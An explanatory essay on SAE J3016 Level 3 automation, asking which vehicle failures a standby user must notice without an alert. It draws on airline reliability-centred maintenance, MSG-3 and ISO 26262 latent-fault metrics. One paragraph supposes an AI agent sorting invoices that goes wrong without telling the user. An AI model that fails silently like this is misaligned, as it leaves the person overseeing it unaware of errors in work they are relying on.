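# Evident system failures that a fallback-ready user must notice without any alert

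## The standby user at Level 3

At Level 3 of driving automation, a car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as in a motorway traffic jam. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must be ready to drive again if needed. Suppose that person is watching a film while the car drives itself in slow traffic. The left front tyre bursts and the car pulls to the left, but no chime sounds and no message appears. What should the person do?

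The term "Level 3" comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (all driving, wherever a person could drive). It is published by SAE International, an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries. In one of its examples, a car's left front tyre bursts in stop-and-go traffic. The user feels the car pull hard to the left, takes over, and moves it onto the shoulder. The example does not say what the user was doing beforehand, but a Level 3 user need not supervise the system while it drives, so they could have been watching a film. Even then, they should notice the burst tyre without an alert and deal with it.

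J3016 is a shared vocabulary that companies and lawmakers may use or ignore. SAE International first issued it in 2014 and revised it in 2021 with the International Organization for Standardization. No test can establish a car's level. The manufacturer assigns the level, and in doing so states how it means to divide the work between the system and the user. A user's role is the part that the design gives the user, however badly the user performs it, so a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep still holds the standby role. The tyre example therefore shows that responding is the user's job, but not that a person absorbed in a film would manage it.

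### The driving task and the system that performs it

SAE International calls the work of driving the dynamic driving task, or DDT. It covers everything a driver does in real time: steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the surroundings and recognising what is there, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable to others with lights, horn and signals. It excludes deciding where to go and when to set off. For comparing levels, the important division is between moving the car and watching the road. A system can hold a lane and keep its distance from the car in front without being able to recognise everything that calls for a response.

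An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole DDT on a sustained basis. SAE International uses this term only for Levels 3 to 5. Systems at Levels 1 and 2, such as adaptive cruise control, perform part of the task and count as driver support. Automatic emergency braking belongs to neither group because it acts only momentarily and doesn't change the driver's role.

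SAE International names three actors in the scheme: the human user, the ADS and the rest of the vehicle. An ADS may share a processor or some code with other parts of the car, but SAE International counts those parts separately for the purposes of the levels. A tyre is part of the vehicle rather than the ADS, so if one bursts, a fully working ADS may be driving a car with a serious fault.

Every Level 3 system also has fixed operating conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. These can limit the system to particular roads, speeds, weather or times of day. A traffic-jam system, for example, might work only on motorways, at low speed, in fair weather and where the lane markings are good. The system will not switch on outside these conditions, and it has to detect when the car is about to leave them. A brief lapse in the conditions need not count as leaving them. In one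 of SAE International's examples, the lane lines fade for a short stretch, and the system continues by using a digital map and the position of the car ahead. Later the lines disappear for longer, and the system asks the user to take over.

### When the system cannot carry on

Automated driving can end because the car is leaving its operating conditions or because something has broken. SAE International defines such a failure broadly, as a malfunction in the driving automation or any other vehicle system that prevents the automation from reliably doing its share of the driving. A failed radar sensor and a burst tyre both qualify.

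Fallback is the response to either event. A person performs it by resuming driving or stopping the car safely, while an ADS performs it by stopping the car safely. A system may be able to drive but not to perform the fallback. For example, it may handle hours of ordinary traffic but have no reliable way to cope with losing its sensors. Level 3 describes such systems, which rely on a human on standby to perform the fallback. SAE International calls this person the fallback-ready user, who need not supervise the system but must be qualified, able to drive, and ready to take over when needed.

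Usually the ADS alerts the user when that moment has come. The alert is called a request to intervene or, in some laws, a transition demand. SAE International gives the example of a failed radar that leaves the ADS unable to reliably detect objects in the car's path. The ADS alerts the user, slows the car, and keeps driving for "at least several seconds" (SAE International gives no exact figure) while the user gets ready. The user then decides whether to continue the trip. If the ADS issued the alert because it cannot handle a crash scene ahead, the user may steer around the wreckage and drive on. If the car is no longer fit to drive, the user brings it to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

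How good a stop has to be is not fully settled. For automated stops at Levels 4 and 5, SAE International accepts anything from halting in the current path to leaving the traffic lanes altogether, depending on the failure and the circumstances. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) is stricter about stops in a live lane. A human driver might have to stop there if a driveshaft breaks or a blizzard makes the road impassable. But an automated system that leaves a working car there has itself failed, on this view, because engineers can design it to cope with malfunctions, while nobody can design a driver to cope with a heart attack. A car with a burst tyre falls between a working car and one with a broken driveshaft. In SAE International's example, it can still reach the shoulder, but only because someone takes the wheel and steers it there.

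SAE International describes a last safeguard called the failure mitigation strategy, a function of the vehicle, not the ADS, that brings the car to a controlled stop in its path. It can activate if the user has left a request to intervene unanswered for too long, or if a failure or outside event is so catastrophic that the ADS can no longer control the car's motion. Neither condition is met for the film-watcher if the ADS is still steering, because the user received no request and the ADS has not been incapacitated. A manufacturer may build in more than Level 3 calls for, and an ADS might detect the burst and respond. If it does not, the user is the only remaining safeguard in the scheme.

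### Levels 2, 3 and 4 compared

The table sets out who does what at the three levels while the automation is on.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | Driving automation system | ADS | ADS |
| Watching the road and responding to it | Driver | ADS | ADS |
| Checking that the automation performs properly | Driver | ADS | ADS |
| Fallback | Driver | Fallback-ready user | ADS |
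| Role of the person in the driver's seat | Driver | Fallback-ready user | Passenger |
| Vehicle failure with no alert | Driver looks out for it and responds | User responds if it is evident | ADS deals with it |

A Level 2 car may steer, accelerate and brake for long stretches, but the person in the driver's seat is still the driver the whole time. The system recognises only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to handle the rest and also watch the system in case it does something wrong. The driver has to look as carefully as ever, even though there may be little to do by hand.

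At Level 3 the ADS monitors the road and its own performance, so the user can turn to something else. Level 4 adds fallback. A public chart of the levels by SAE International (2021) describes what Level 3 and Level 4 features do in identical terms: both can drive the car under limited conditions and will not operate outside them. A passenger could not tell them apart in ordinary driving. The difference appears when something goes wrong or the motorway ends. A Level 4 car may well sound an alert as the motorway ends, and a user who wants to complete the trip should then take the wheel. If the user sleeps through the alert, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition, and the user loses some time. A Level 3 user who sleeps has abandoned a job on which the safety of the car depends.

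Some Level 3 systems can reach a minimal risk condition in some situations. One such system might pull onto the shoulder when a free shoulder lies next to the lane, but be unable to do anything comparable when there is none. SAE International still classifies it as Level 3. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition whenever its operating conditions end or a failure requires it, and a system that can do so most of the time does not count as a partial Level 4. The rule is strict because a user who has to step in even rarely must always be ready to do so.

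Level 3 is hardest to pin down in the last row of the table. SAE International describes the same fault at two other levels, a malfunctioning brake caliper that makes the car pull to the left under braking. With a Level 2 system in stop-and-go traffic, the driver sees the car drifting out of its lane and corrects it or switches the system off. With a Level 4 system in the same traffic, the ADS recognises and corrects the drift, then continues with reduced capability until it reaches a minimal risk condition. There is no Level 3 version of the example, and it is not obvious what would happen in one, because the user is not watching the lane. SAE International assigns monitoring of the vehicle's own condition to the ADS only from Level 4 upwards, although a particular Level 3 system may do some of it. Monitoring here means actively gathering and assessing information to find out whether something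 is wrong, and at Level 3 neither the user nor the ADS is required to do that for the brakes.

SAE International relies on the user's receptivity instead of monitoring. Receptivity is the ability to turn one's attention reliably to a stimulus when it occurs, without having watched for it. Relying on this seems reasonable for a burst tyre that wrenches the car to one side, but much less so for the caliper in the Level 2 example, which pulls the car only slightly.

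### Two occasions for taking over

A Level 3 user therefore has to act when there is a request to intervene, and also when the vehicle evidently fails, even if no request accompanies the failure. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026) mentions both in its short description of Level 3: "human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". SAE International cautions that these short descriptions are not the definitions, but it still chose to mention malfunctions in a single line meant to distinguish Level 3 from the neighbouring levels. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy of automated mobility, adopts SAE International's 2021 definition, including evident failures, as the current consensus.

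Few people hold this role now. Mercedes-Benz and BMW, the first carmakers to win approval for Level 3 in Europe, have paused its development, while Changan and BAIC have deployed Level 3 systems in China under conditional permits, according to *Η κούρσα για την αυτόνομη οδήγηση στρέφεται στα συστήματα Επιπέδου 2*, an article on the Greek business site Newmoney.

A request to intervene and an evident system failure place different demands on the user. Engineers design the request so that a distracted person will notice it. They can choose its sound, brightness and timing, test it on drivers, and make it more insistent if the drivers miss it. The ADS also keeps driving for several seconds after the request, which gives the user a grace period. A burst tyre has no designed signal, so the user must notice it from how the car feels, and SAE International specifies no grace period for it. The user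 must also work out what has happened. A user who has read the manual knows that a request means "take over", but a jolt may mean a burst tyre or a pothole that the ADS has already dealt with.

A fallback-ready user must notice evident vehicle failures even when the system issues no request to intervene. A failure is evident here if a person in a given role would notice its effects without an alert and without checking for them. Whether a failure is evident therefore depends on the person's role as well as the failure itself. A driver with both hands on the wheel may immediately feel a fault that a person watching a film with both hands in their lap would miss.

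The same question arises for an AI agent, which is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. A user might ask an agent to sort several years of invoices and then turn to something else, expecting the agent to ask if it needs help. If the agent goes wrong and does not ask, the user is in much the same position as the film-watcher, but may not have a cue like the lurch to the left that something is wrong.

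## What SAE J3016 expects when no request arrives

The 2021 edition of SAE J3016 covers unannounced vehicle failures in a few scattered notes and examples. It defines the fallback-ready user as someone receptive to requests to intervene and to "evident" vehicle failures. A note to the definition of Level 3 adds that such failures do not necessarily trigger a request, and mentions a broken body or suspension part. Readers have to work out from the examples how obvious a failure must be to count as evident.

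### Receptivity and monitoring

SAE International uses everyday cases to explain the difference between receptivity and monitoring. A person can become aware of a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having monitored either one, and a car user can become aware that a trailer hitch has fallen off without having watched the hitch. But a driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, has to monitor both the road and the cruise control, and should not wait for an alert before paying attention.

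A Level 3 user needs receptivity both to recognise a request to intervene, such as a chime from the dashboard, and to notice a lurch of the car. Manufacturers design the chime to attract attention, but not the lurch or the loss of a trailer hitch. The hitch example concerns a user who has already become aware of the loss, and SAE International does not claim that most users would. The example shows only that people sometimes notice things they were not watching for. Receptivity is a stronger condition, because by definition the person must be able to focus on a stimulus "reliably and appropriately".

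### The test behind the examples

Besides the burst tyre that pulls the car to the left, SAE International describes one that makes the car handle very poorly. This gives the user "ample kinesthetic feedback" that something is wrong, meaning they feel it through the movement of their own body as the car tugs them sideways.

In a contrasting example, a Level 3 system is driving on a free-flowing highway when the glass falls out of the left side mirror. The user is receptive but does not notice. SAE International does not expect them to, because the loss is not apparent and does not impair the ADS's driving.

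Together the examples imply a test, although SAE International does not state it explicitly. The user should respond without a request if the fault is in the vehicle rather than the ADS, impairs the ADS's driving, and is apparent to someone who is not looking for it. The table applies this test to the faults discussed in connection with Level 3.

| Fault | Location | Impairs the ADS's driving | Apparent without an alert | Expected of the user |
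|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst front tyre | Vehicle | Yes | Yes | Take over |
| Broken body or suspension part | Vehicle | Yes | Yes, if "evident" | Take over |
| Mirror glass falls out | Vehicle | No | No | Nothing |
| Trailer hitch falls off | Vehicle | Not stated | Possibly | Not stated |
| Failed radar sensor | ADS | Yes | Not stated | Respond to the request |

The mirror is an easy case because its loss is neither apparent nor harmful to the ADS's driving. It gives no guidance on faults that are only one of the two. A loose exhaust pipe may rattle loudly without affecting how the car drives, so the user would notice it and could reasonably go back to the film. A slow brake fluid leak is much more dangerous. The car gradually loses its ability to stop, but the user may feel nothing until it fails to stop. Under the implied test, the user isn't expected to notice the leak, which is fair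 to the user but leaves the car just as dangerous.

The condition about impairment also concerns only the ADS. An ADS that relies on its own cameras and radar is not impaired when the glass falls out of the left mirror. But if it issues a request to intervene a minute later, the user has to drive without that mirror, perhaps across a lane of fast traffic. SAE J3016 does not discuss this case.

The threshold for impairment is fairly low. In a note to its definition of a system failure, SAE International includes any vehicle fault that keeps the automation from performing at full capability as designed. A fault can do this well before it makes the car lurch, so some faults will count as failures but be too mild for anyone to feel. Under the implied test, no human is responsible for noticing them.

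### Where the wording is loose

SAE International's guiding principles for J3016 include "avoid or define ambiguous terms", but the document does not define "evident". It describes the mirror loss as "not apparent" and, near the end, refers to a "kinesthetically apparent" vehicle failure. The last phrase is much narrower, because a user might see the bonnet fly up, hear metal grinding or smell burning brakes without feeling any change in the car's motion. A broken body part, one of the document's examples, may well be easier to hear or see than to feel. A remote user, whom SAE International also allows at Level 3, would not feel the car move without special equipment.

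The definitions are also somewhat circular, because a receptive user is one who notices evident failures, and an evident failure seems to be one that a receptive user would notice. If a user absorbed in a film misses a moderate pull to the left, one could say either that the user was not receptive or that the failure was not evident. The definitions don't settle which is right, and the answer matters a great deal to a user facing blame for a crash. The burst tyre avoids this problem because the pull is so strong that almost anyone would agree the failure is evident. An independent standard would have to come from outside the definitions, such as a measured force on the body or the share of distracted people who notice a given fault in a trial.

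SAE J3016 also omits the word "evident" from some of its most prominent passages. The word appears only in a note to the formal definition of Level 3, and in neither of the tables that summarise the levels. In the table of roles, the user is receptive to relevant failures in vehicle systems and performs the fallback in a timely manner "upon occurrence". Read literally, this means the user's job begins when the part breaks, even if no one could have noticed. By contrast, a passage introducing the levels describes a user who can resume driving "when alerted to the need to do so", which could exclude unannounced failures altogether.

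The most sensible reading lies between these two. Receptivity is a response to a stimulus, so a failure that produces no stimulus cannot require a response. The mirror example supports this reading, since the user misses the loss and is still receptive. But a company that copied only the table of roles into its documents would give its customers a job that nobody could do. A smaller confusion is that the note on monitoring the vehicle's condition refers to the "human driver" at Level 3, although in SAE International's scheme the person in the driver's seat is not a driver while the ADS is engaged.

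### How the wording changed from 2016 to 2021

The expectation predates the 2021 edition and remains in the short description of Level 3 from September 2026. In 2016, SAE International already defined the fallback-ready user as receptive to evident failures. The 2016 text also included the fire alarm, the trailer hitch, the mirror and the note about a broken body or suspension part.

SAE International changed its main Level 3 example in 2021. In the 2016 and 2018 versions, the left front tie rod, a link that turns the wheel when the driver steers, broke and the user felt the car pull "dramatically" to the left. The 2021 version uses a burst tyre instead and keeps the tie rod only as an example for drivers at Levels 0 to 2. SAE gives no reason for the change. One possible reason is that the user could more believably reach the shoulder with a burst tyre. A driver can usually still steer with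 one, whereas a broken tie rod disconnects a front wheel from the steering.

Other edits bear more directly on what counts as evident:

- In 2018 SAE International added the discussion that refers to a "kinesthetically-apparent" failure. The 2016 edition has no such phrase, so the emphasis on bodily feeling grew over time.
- The 2016 and 2018 editions excuse the user from noticing the mirror only because the loss is not apparent. The point about the ADS's driving dates from 2021.
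- Both earlier editions contain the note "Monitoring includes receptivity", which SAE International dropped in 2021. The note was consistent with the rest, since a person who monitors something is presumably also receptive to it, while a receptive person need not monitor anything. But it was easy to misread as making receptivity a kind of monitoring.

Earlier editions of SAE J3016 describe a request to intervene as coming early enough for "a typical person" to respond appropriately. The 2021 edition refers instead to the fallback-ready user, whether in the car or remote. These changes affect how much time and help the user can count on. The typical person was at least a rough yardstick, although SAE International applied it only to requests, never to failures that the user must notice without an alert.

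The 2021 definition of Level 3 also adds the qualification that the ADS performs the entire driving task under "routine/normal operation". SAE International defines this as operation within the system's operating conditions while no relevant failure is occurring. Once a tyre bursts, operation is no longer routine, and the definition no longer implies that the ADS can do all the driving. A user who has felt a lurch but received no request therefore has neither that assurance nor the grace period that follows a request. The ADS may hold the car steady for a while, depending on its design.

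### Roles without requirements

These expectations are not duties for users, because J3016 states that it is not a specification and imposes no requirements. For example, a feature that occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback does not meet the definition of Level 4, but that does not make it "non-compliant" or "unsafe". The assignment of roles is also technical rather than legal. When J3016 expects a user to notice a broken suspension part, it is describing what the design of a Level 3 system assumes, not whether a court should blame a user who misses the fault.

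The definition of a fallback-ready user includes being receptive, so it is awkward that a sleeping user still holds that role. These two claims are consistent if the definition describes a job that the sleeping user is failing to do.

Manufacturers can help people fill the fallback-ready role to some extent. SAE International notes that user monitoring systems are mainly useful at Levels 2 and 3, to counter misuse. A camera could detect that the user has fallen asleep or left the seat. It would be harder to determine from a camera whether a user who is awake and watching a film would recognise a pull to the left as a mechanical fault. Manufacturers can also use the owner's manual, since SAE International expects them to tell users about a system's limitations and what to do, if anything, when the automation or the vehicle fails.

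### Who detects what

While a Level 3 system is engaged, the ADS monitors the road and its own driving, but nobody has to monitor the condition of the rest of the vehicle. SAE International relies on the human's receptivity to evident failures there.

The human has one active check to make, before the automated part of the trip. In the table of roles, the driver of a Level 3 car verifies that the vehicle is ready to operate and then decides whether to engage the ADS. The 2021 edition does not list what this check involves, but in 2016 SAE International did so for a dispatcher, who sends out vehicles at Levels 4 and 5. That list included tyre pressure, fluid levels, clean and working lights, and any relevant failure reported by the on-board diagnostics. A Level 3 driver who checked the same things would catch some faults that nobody could feel later, such as a tyre that is already low. The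 check would miss a fault that develops on the motorway, and once the ADS is engaged the human only has to be receptive.

This division is less clear in practice. An ADS that monitors its own driving should detect that the car keeps drifting out of its lane, even if it cannot detect that a tyre has burst. A vehicle fault can therefore appear as poor driving by the ADS. J3016 does not explain whether the ADS should then issue a request. Its table of roles calls for one when the ADS itself has failed or is about to leave its operating conditions, and a burst tyre does not clearly fit either description. A cautious manufacturer would presumably build in a request anyway, and J3016 does not discourage this, because its levels describe minimum capabilities.

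### Why the system must give way at once

SAE International expects a Level 3 system to hand over the driving whenever the user asks, and in the table of roles it disengages immediately. The stated reason is that the user must be able to perform the fallback whenever necessary, including after a vehicle failure that the ADS may not be monitoring. The example is again a broken suspension part. If the ADS has no information about the suspension, it has no basis for deciding that the user is wrong to take over.

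At Level 4, the ADS may delay handing over control. SAE International describes a system that hands over gradually in a tight curve, as the user's steering shows that they are fully engaged in driving again. Another system, driving in a fast, closely spaced convoy, leaves the convoy before handing over because a human might not be able to drive safely that close to other vehicles. Such delays make sense when the ADS monitors the vehicle's condition and can bring it to a safe stop without help. At Level 3, a delay could leave the car under the control of a system that has not detected the fault.

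Immediate handover is risky, though, because it works just as quickly for a user who is mistaken. Someone watching a film might feel a hard jolt, mistake a pothole for a broken suspension and grab the wheel. They would get control of the car straight away, perhaps in the middle of a tight curve. SAE International accepts this risk at Level 3 without discussing it. The alternative would be a system that could overrule the only person able to notice the fault.

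### Failures that the driving system does not detect in itself

So far the ADS has been working properly in a faulty vehicle. Suppose instead that the vehicle is sound, but a knock has pushed one of the ADS's cameras slightly out of line. The ADS misplaces the lane by half a metre and steers smoothly along the wrong path. Its self-checks don't detect the failure, so it issues no request.

At Level 2, the driver would have to notice such a failure, since supervising the system includes checking how well it drives. At Level 3, SAE International gives that check to the ADS. According to one note, if a Level 3 ADS fails, it "will issue a request to intervene" in time for the user to respond. This wording implies that the ADS always detects the failure. The table of roles is worded more carefully, with the ADS determining whether it has failed and issuing a request if so. Neither passage covers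 an ADS that has failed but wrongly determines that it has not.

The clauses of SAE J3016 differ on whether the user should notice an ADS failure that triggers no request. The definition of Level 3 refers to failures in "other vehicle systems", which excludes the ADS. The definition of the fallback-ready user refers to evident failures "in the vehicle", and SAE International elsewhere treats the vehicle and the ADS as separate. But the note on the fire alarm describes a Level 3 user as receptive to "alerts or other indicators" of a system failure, and the standard defines "system failure" to include malfunctions of the ADS. Under that wording, a user who felt the ADS swerve for no reason would be expected to respond.

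The disagreement hardly matters when the car swerves violently. The user cannot tell from the swerve whether a tyre or the software caused it, and has good reason to take over either way. The misaligned camera is a harder case because the car moves smoothly and the user, who need not supervise, may have no reason to look up until the car scrapes a barrier.

The failure mitigation strategy would not activate either, since there is no unanswered request and the ADS can still steer. SAE J3016 mentions errors of this kind in one passage, which includes "undiagnosed driving automation system errors" among the events that must be detected and responded to on the road. This is useful at Level 2, where the driver completes this part of the task and can correct an error that the automation has missed. At Level 3 the ADS performs all of this part, so it must respond to an error that it has not diagnosed.

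An ADS could detect errors it would otherwise miss if engineers built it with a second, independent set of sensors and software. A misaligned camera, for example, would then disagree with a digital map or a second camera, and the ADS could issue a request. SAE International does not call for such a design at Level 3, in keeping with its policy of imposing no requirements. It could fairly reply that J3016 describes whose role it is to detect a failure, and that this remains the role of the ADS even when the ADS performs it badly.

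A Level 4 car has the same weakness, since its passengers have no part in checking the ADS. At Level 3, however, the design already depends on a qualified person in the driver's seat who is awake and able to take over. SAE International clearly expects that person to notice a burst tyre, but it is unclear whether they are also expected to notice the ADS steering towards the wrong lane.

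## Evident and hidden failures in reliability engineering

SAE J3016 does not define "evident", but airline engineers had to define the word in the 1970s to plan inspections. Mechanics can wait for a report of any failure the pilots will notice, but they have to inspect parts for the rest.

In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, Nowlan and Heap (1978) described a way to make that choice for every important part of an aircraft. Both worked for United Airlines, and the US Department of Defense sponsored the book. Airlines had traditionally overhauled parts at fixed ages, but Nowlan and Heap reported that the reliability of most complex equipment does not depend directly on its age. They instead planned maintenance around the consequences of each failure, which depend heavily on whether anybody knows it has happened.

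### What makes a function evident

Nowlan and Heap call a function evident if its failure will be "evident to the operating crew during the performance of normal duties", and hidden otherwise. The definition repeats the word it explains and gives no threshold of noise or force, but it states who has to notice the failure and what they are doing at the time. Readers of J3016 have to work out both from examples.

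The definition applies to functions because one part may have several. An aircraft's brakes let the pilot stop the plane, brake gently, steer on the ground by braking one side harder, and avoid skidding. A pilot would notice the loss of ordinary braking on the next landing, but the loss of skid protection might go unnoticed until the plane landed on a wet runway. If even one function of a part is hidden, mechanics have to plan for it.

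An observer can detect a failure only from the right position, which may be a place, a moment or access to test equipment. The observer also needs standards for recognising the condition as a failure. Anyone on board can recognise a broken seat recliner. But when an engine's instruments give erratic readings, the pilots may shut the engine down and report an engine failure, and a mechanic may later find that only the instruments were faulty. Only the pilots could observe the fault, but they could not tell it from an engine failure. With loose turbine blades, the pilots might well understand the danger, but the engine runs normally, so they have nothing to observe. A mechanic finds the loose blades by slowly turning the turbine and feeling the blades with a probe.

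A Level 3 user who cannot interpret a jolt faces the same uncertainty as the pilots with the faulty instruments. Airlines require crews to report anything questionable, and at most airlines crews can contact maintenance specialists during the flight for advice on whether to land or carry on. A user watching a film may have only seconds to decide, with no specialist to call.

Pilots are well placed to notice failures. Nowlan and Heap cite a study of a fleet of Boeing 747s over 51,400 operating hours in 1975. Crews made 66.1 per cent of the failure reports that arose while the planes were away from their maintenance base. The other 33.9 per cent included faults that mechanics caught before they became serious, so that figure doesn't measure how many failures were hidden from the crew. The crews were also flying the aircraft, with a panel of instruments in front of them.

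In the airline sense, a failure is evident even if the crew learns of it only from a warning light, so designers can usually make a hidden function evident by adding one. "Evident" has a narrower meaning in J3016, where the user must notice the failure without an alert. A Level 3 user might also miss a warning light that a pilot would see, because the user has no duty to look at the dashboard.

### The first question in the decision tree

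In reliability-centred maintenance, analysts work through a decision tree for each failure, first asking whether the operating crew would notice it during normal duties. If so, the analysts ask whether the failure could directly endanger the aircraft and, if not, whether it would disrupt operations. An airline may reasonably allow an evident failure that does neither, because the only cost is the repair. If the crew would not notice the failure, mechanics must inspect the item at intervals to find out whether it has already failed, unless another maintenance task already covers it.

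The failure of an engine's fire detector is an example of a hidden failure. The detector is active whenever the engine runs, but it signals the pilots only if there is a fire, so they would not notice if it had failed. A mechanic therefore has to test it. A failure of the fire extinguisher is also hidden, because the extinguisher does nothing until somebody needs it.

Suppose that several turbine blades break away. The crew notices at once because the engine vibrates heavily and loses thrust, so the analysts go on to consider safety. Flying blades could damage the plane, so mechanics inspect the blades for looseness, which appears well before any blade separates.

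Nowlan and Heap have analysts classify a function as hidden when they do not know whether the crew would notice its failure. If the crew would have noticed, the airline has paid for some unnecessary inspections. Wrongly classifying a hidden function as evident could leave a failed fire detector in service for months.

According to Nowlan and Heap, every failure that could directly affect safety is evident to the crew, because a failure without evident results cannot, by definition, have a direct effect on safety. This reasoning needs care when engineers apply it to cars, because it leaves open when the evidence arrives. If a car slowly loses its brake fluid, the failure is evident to the user when the car fails to stop. That may be enough for a maintenance planner, who needs to know that somebody will report the failure, but a person who must prevent the crash needs the evidence earlier.

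Airlines and aircraft manufacturers still use this approach in MSG-3, a document named after the industry's Maintenance Steering Group. MSG-3 analysts first ask nearly the same question, whether the loss of a function is evident to the operating crew during normal duties. If it is hidden, they ask whether it would endanger the aircraft in combination with one further failure of a related or backup system. Manufacturers often answer that the pilot could prevent any effect on safety, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *IAM 2025 minutes of meeting* (2025). The minutes describe a proposal that the analysis clearly state which functions are inhibited, so that reviewers can judge such claims. The makers of Level 3 cars could usefully do the same wherever their safety case depends on the user stepping in.

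SAE International extended reliability-centered maintenance (RCM) beyond aviation. Its *Evaluation Criteria for Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM) Processes* (2009), or JA1011, lists the minimum characteristics of a genuine RCM process for any organisation that manages physical equipment. *A Guide to the Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM) Standard* (2011), or JA1012, explains those criteria. Reliamag's *How to Perform RCM* reports that many methods sold as RCM do not satisfy JA1011, and that JA1011 was revised again in November 2024.

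JA1011 also defines hidden failures from the crew's point of view. The engineering software company Bentley uses the same wording in its help pages, where a hidden failure is one that does not become "apparent to the operating crew under normal circumstances" if it occurs on its own. The condition "on its own" matters when a part has a backup. In some aircraft, two concentric shafts control the elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down, and either shaft is enough. The pilots feel no difference if one breaks, but if the other then breaks too, they lose control of the elevator and will certainly notice. An analyst who considered only the loss of both shafts would call the failure evident and overlook the first, hidden break.

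### How losing a duty hides a failure

Because the definition refers to normal duties, a failure can change from evident to hidden without any change in the part. Under MSG-3, these duties include following the procedures and checks in the flight manual and noticing trouble through the senses, such as a smell, a vibration or a change in the force needed to move a control. A pilot can notice a change in force only while handling the control.

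If a car's power steering loses half its assistance, a driver feels the wheel become heavy in the first tight turn. A Level 3 user with both hands off the wheel feels nothing, and the ADS may still manage the turn. The failure is the same, but the user is no longer doing the task that would have revealed it. Engineers who reused the failure analysis from the manually driven car for a Level 3 version would therefore wrongly record this failure as evident.

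Even in aviation, with its trained crews and written procedures, people have found normal duties hard to define. EASA's list of issue papers about MSG-3 and the process around it includes papers titled "Recognition of evident failure" from 2001 and 2004, and another from 2004 on identifying the "normal" duties of flight crews. Papers from 2009 concern failures that become evident during a pre-flight inspection, or through crew actions that the flight manual does not call for. In 2022 EASA submitted a paper on managing the assumptions that analysts take from flight manuals. Engineers would have more trouble defining normal duties for a Level 3 user, whose duties are to stay awake, stay in the seat and be ready to respond.

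An operator can also reveal some hidden failures by adding duties. Nowlan and Heap note that crews often have to make special checks on hidden functions. A Level 3 driver's check before engaging the ADS serves the same purpose.

### Detected, perceived and latent faults in cars

A failure is evident in the airline sense whether the driver learns of it from a warning light or from a heavy steering wheel. ISO 26262, the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, distinguishes these cases for multiple-point faults, which are dangerous only in combination with another fault. Such a fault is detected if a safety mechanism, such as a self-test, finds it within a set time. It is perceived if the driver infers it from unusual behaviour of the car. If neither happens in time, it is latent.

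A perceived fault is the closest equivalent of an evident failure in J3016, because the person learns of it from the car's behaviour and not from an alert. However, ISO defines a perceived fault in terms of a driver, and a Level 3 user is not driving.

Engineers use the latent-fault metric to measure how well a design avoids latent faults:

**Latent-fault metric = 1 − Σλ(latent) / Σ(λ − λ(single-point) − λ(residual))**

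Here λ is the failure rate of a safety-related piece of hardware, and the sums run over all such hardware in the system. Single-point and residual faults are both dangerous on their own. Single-point faults have no safety mechanism to control them, while residual faults escape a mechanism that controls other faults in the same part. The metric excludes both kinds and gives the share of the remaining failure rate that is not latent. Perceived faults count as not latent, just as detected ones do, so they raise the metric. ISO's targets are at least 60, 80 and 90 per cent for hazard classes B, C and D, with D the most demanding.

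A hypothetical steering system has a motor with two sets of windings. If one set fails, the wheel becomes heavy but the car can still steer. If both fail, it may not. In this example, all the safety-related hardware together fails 1,000 times per billion hours. The table divides up those failures, first with a driver steering and then with a fallback-ready user who never touches the wheel. The numbers are illustrative.

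| Faults per billion hours | Driver steering | Standby user watching a film |
|---|---|---|
| Single-point and residual | 10 | 10 |
| Safe | 400 | 400 |
| Detected | 450 | 450 |
| Perceived | 90 | 0 |
| Latent | 50 | 140 |
| Latent-fault metric | 94.9% | 85.9% |

With a driver, the metric is 1 − 50/990, or about 95 per cent, which meets the class D target of 90 per cent. With the standby user, the 90 faults that a driver would have perceived become latent. The metric falls to 1 − 140/990, or about 86 per cent, which misses the target even though every component is as reliable as before. To meet the target again, the engineers could leave at most 99 latent faults per billion hours, so they would need new self-tests that catch at least 41 of the 90.

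This recount is a worst case. Some of the 90 faults might shake the car hard enough for the film-watcher to notice. The user might notice others when taking the wheel at the end of the motorway, and engineers can still count these as perceived if that happens within the time allowed for finding the fault. A careful analysis would therefore check, for each of the 90 faults, whether a person who is not steering would notice it in time.

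ISO 26262 covers only electrical and electronic faults, so it does not classify a broken suspension arm as perceived or latent, although a broken suspension part is one of J3016's examples. It covers the electronics of a tyre-pressure sensor but not the tyre. The metric is narrower still because it counts random hardware faults and not software errors, so a design could score 99 per cent and still contain a software error that steers the car smoothly into the wrong lane. ISO 26262 addresses software errors through requirements on how engineers develop and test the software.

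### The cost of a failure that nobody knows about

A hidden failure removes a protection but does no harm until something else fails or somebody needs the lost function. Nowlan and Heap illustrate this with two items that each have a 0.99 chance of surviving a two-hour flight, a deliberately poor figure. If both work at take-off, the chance that both fail during the flight is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 flights. If one has already failed without anyone knowing, only the other has to fail, and the chance rises to 0.01, or once in 100 flights.

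US aviation rules (*14 C.F.R. § 25.4*) define a significant latent failure as a latent failure that would be hazardous or catastrophic in combination with one or more other specific failures or events.

The risk depends on how long the failure stays hidden. PTC's *SAE Fault Tree Calculations*, a help page for reliability software, defines the exposure time as the period between when an item was last known to work and when it will next be known to work. This period may be longer or shorter than a flight. A maintenance check or an automatic monitor that repeatedly tests the item can end it.

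Suppose a part fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and a mechanic checks it every T hours, always finds a failure and repairs it immediately. At a time t after a check, the probability that the part has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This probability rises in nearly a straight line, from zero just after one check to about λT just before the next. Its average is half the final value:

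**Mean unavailability ≈ λT/2**

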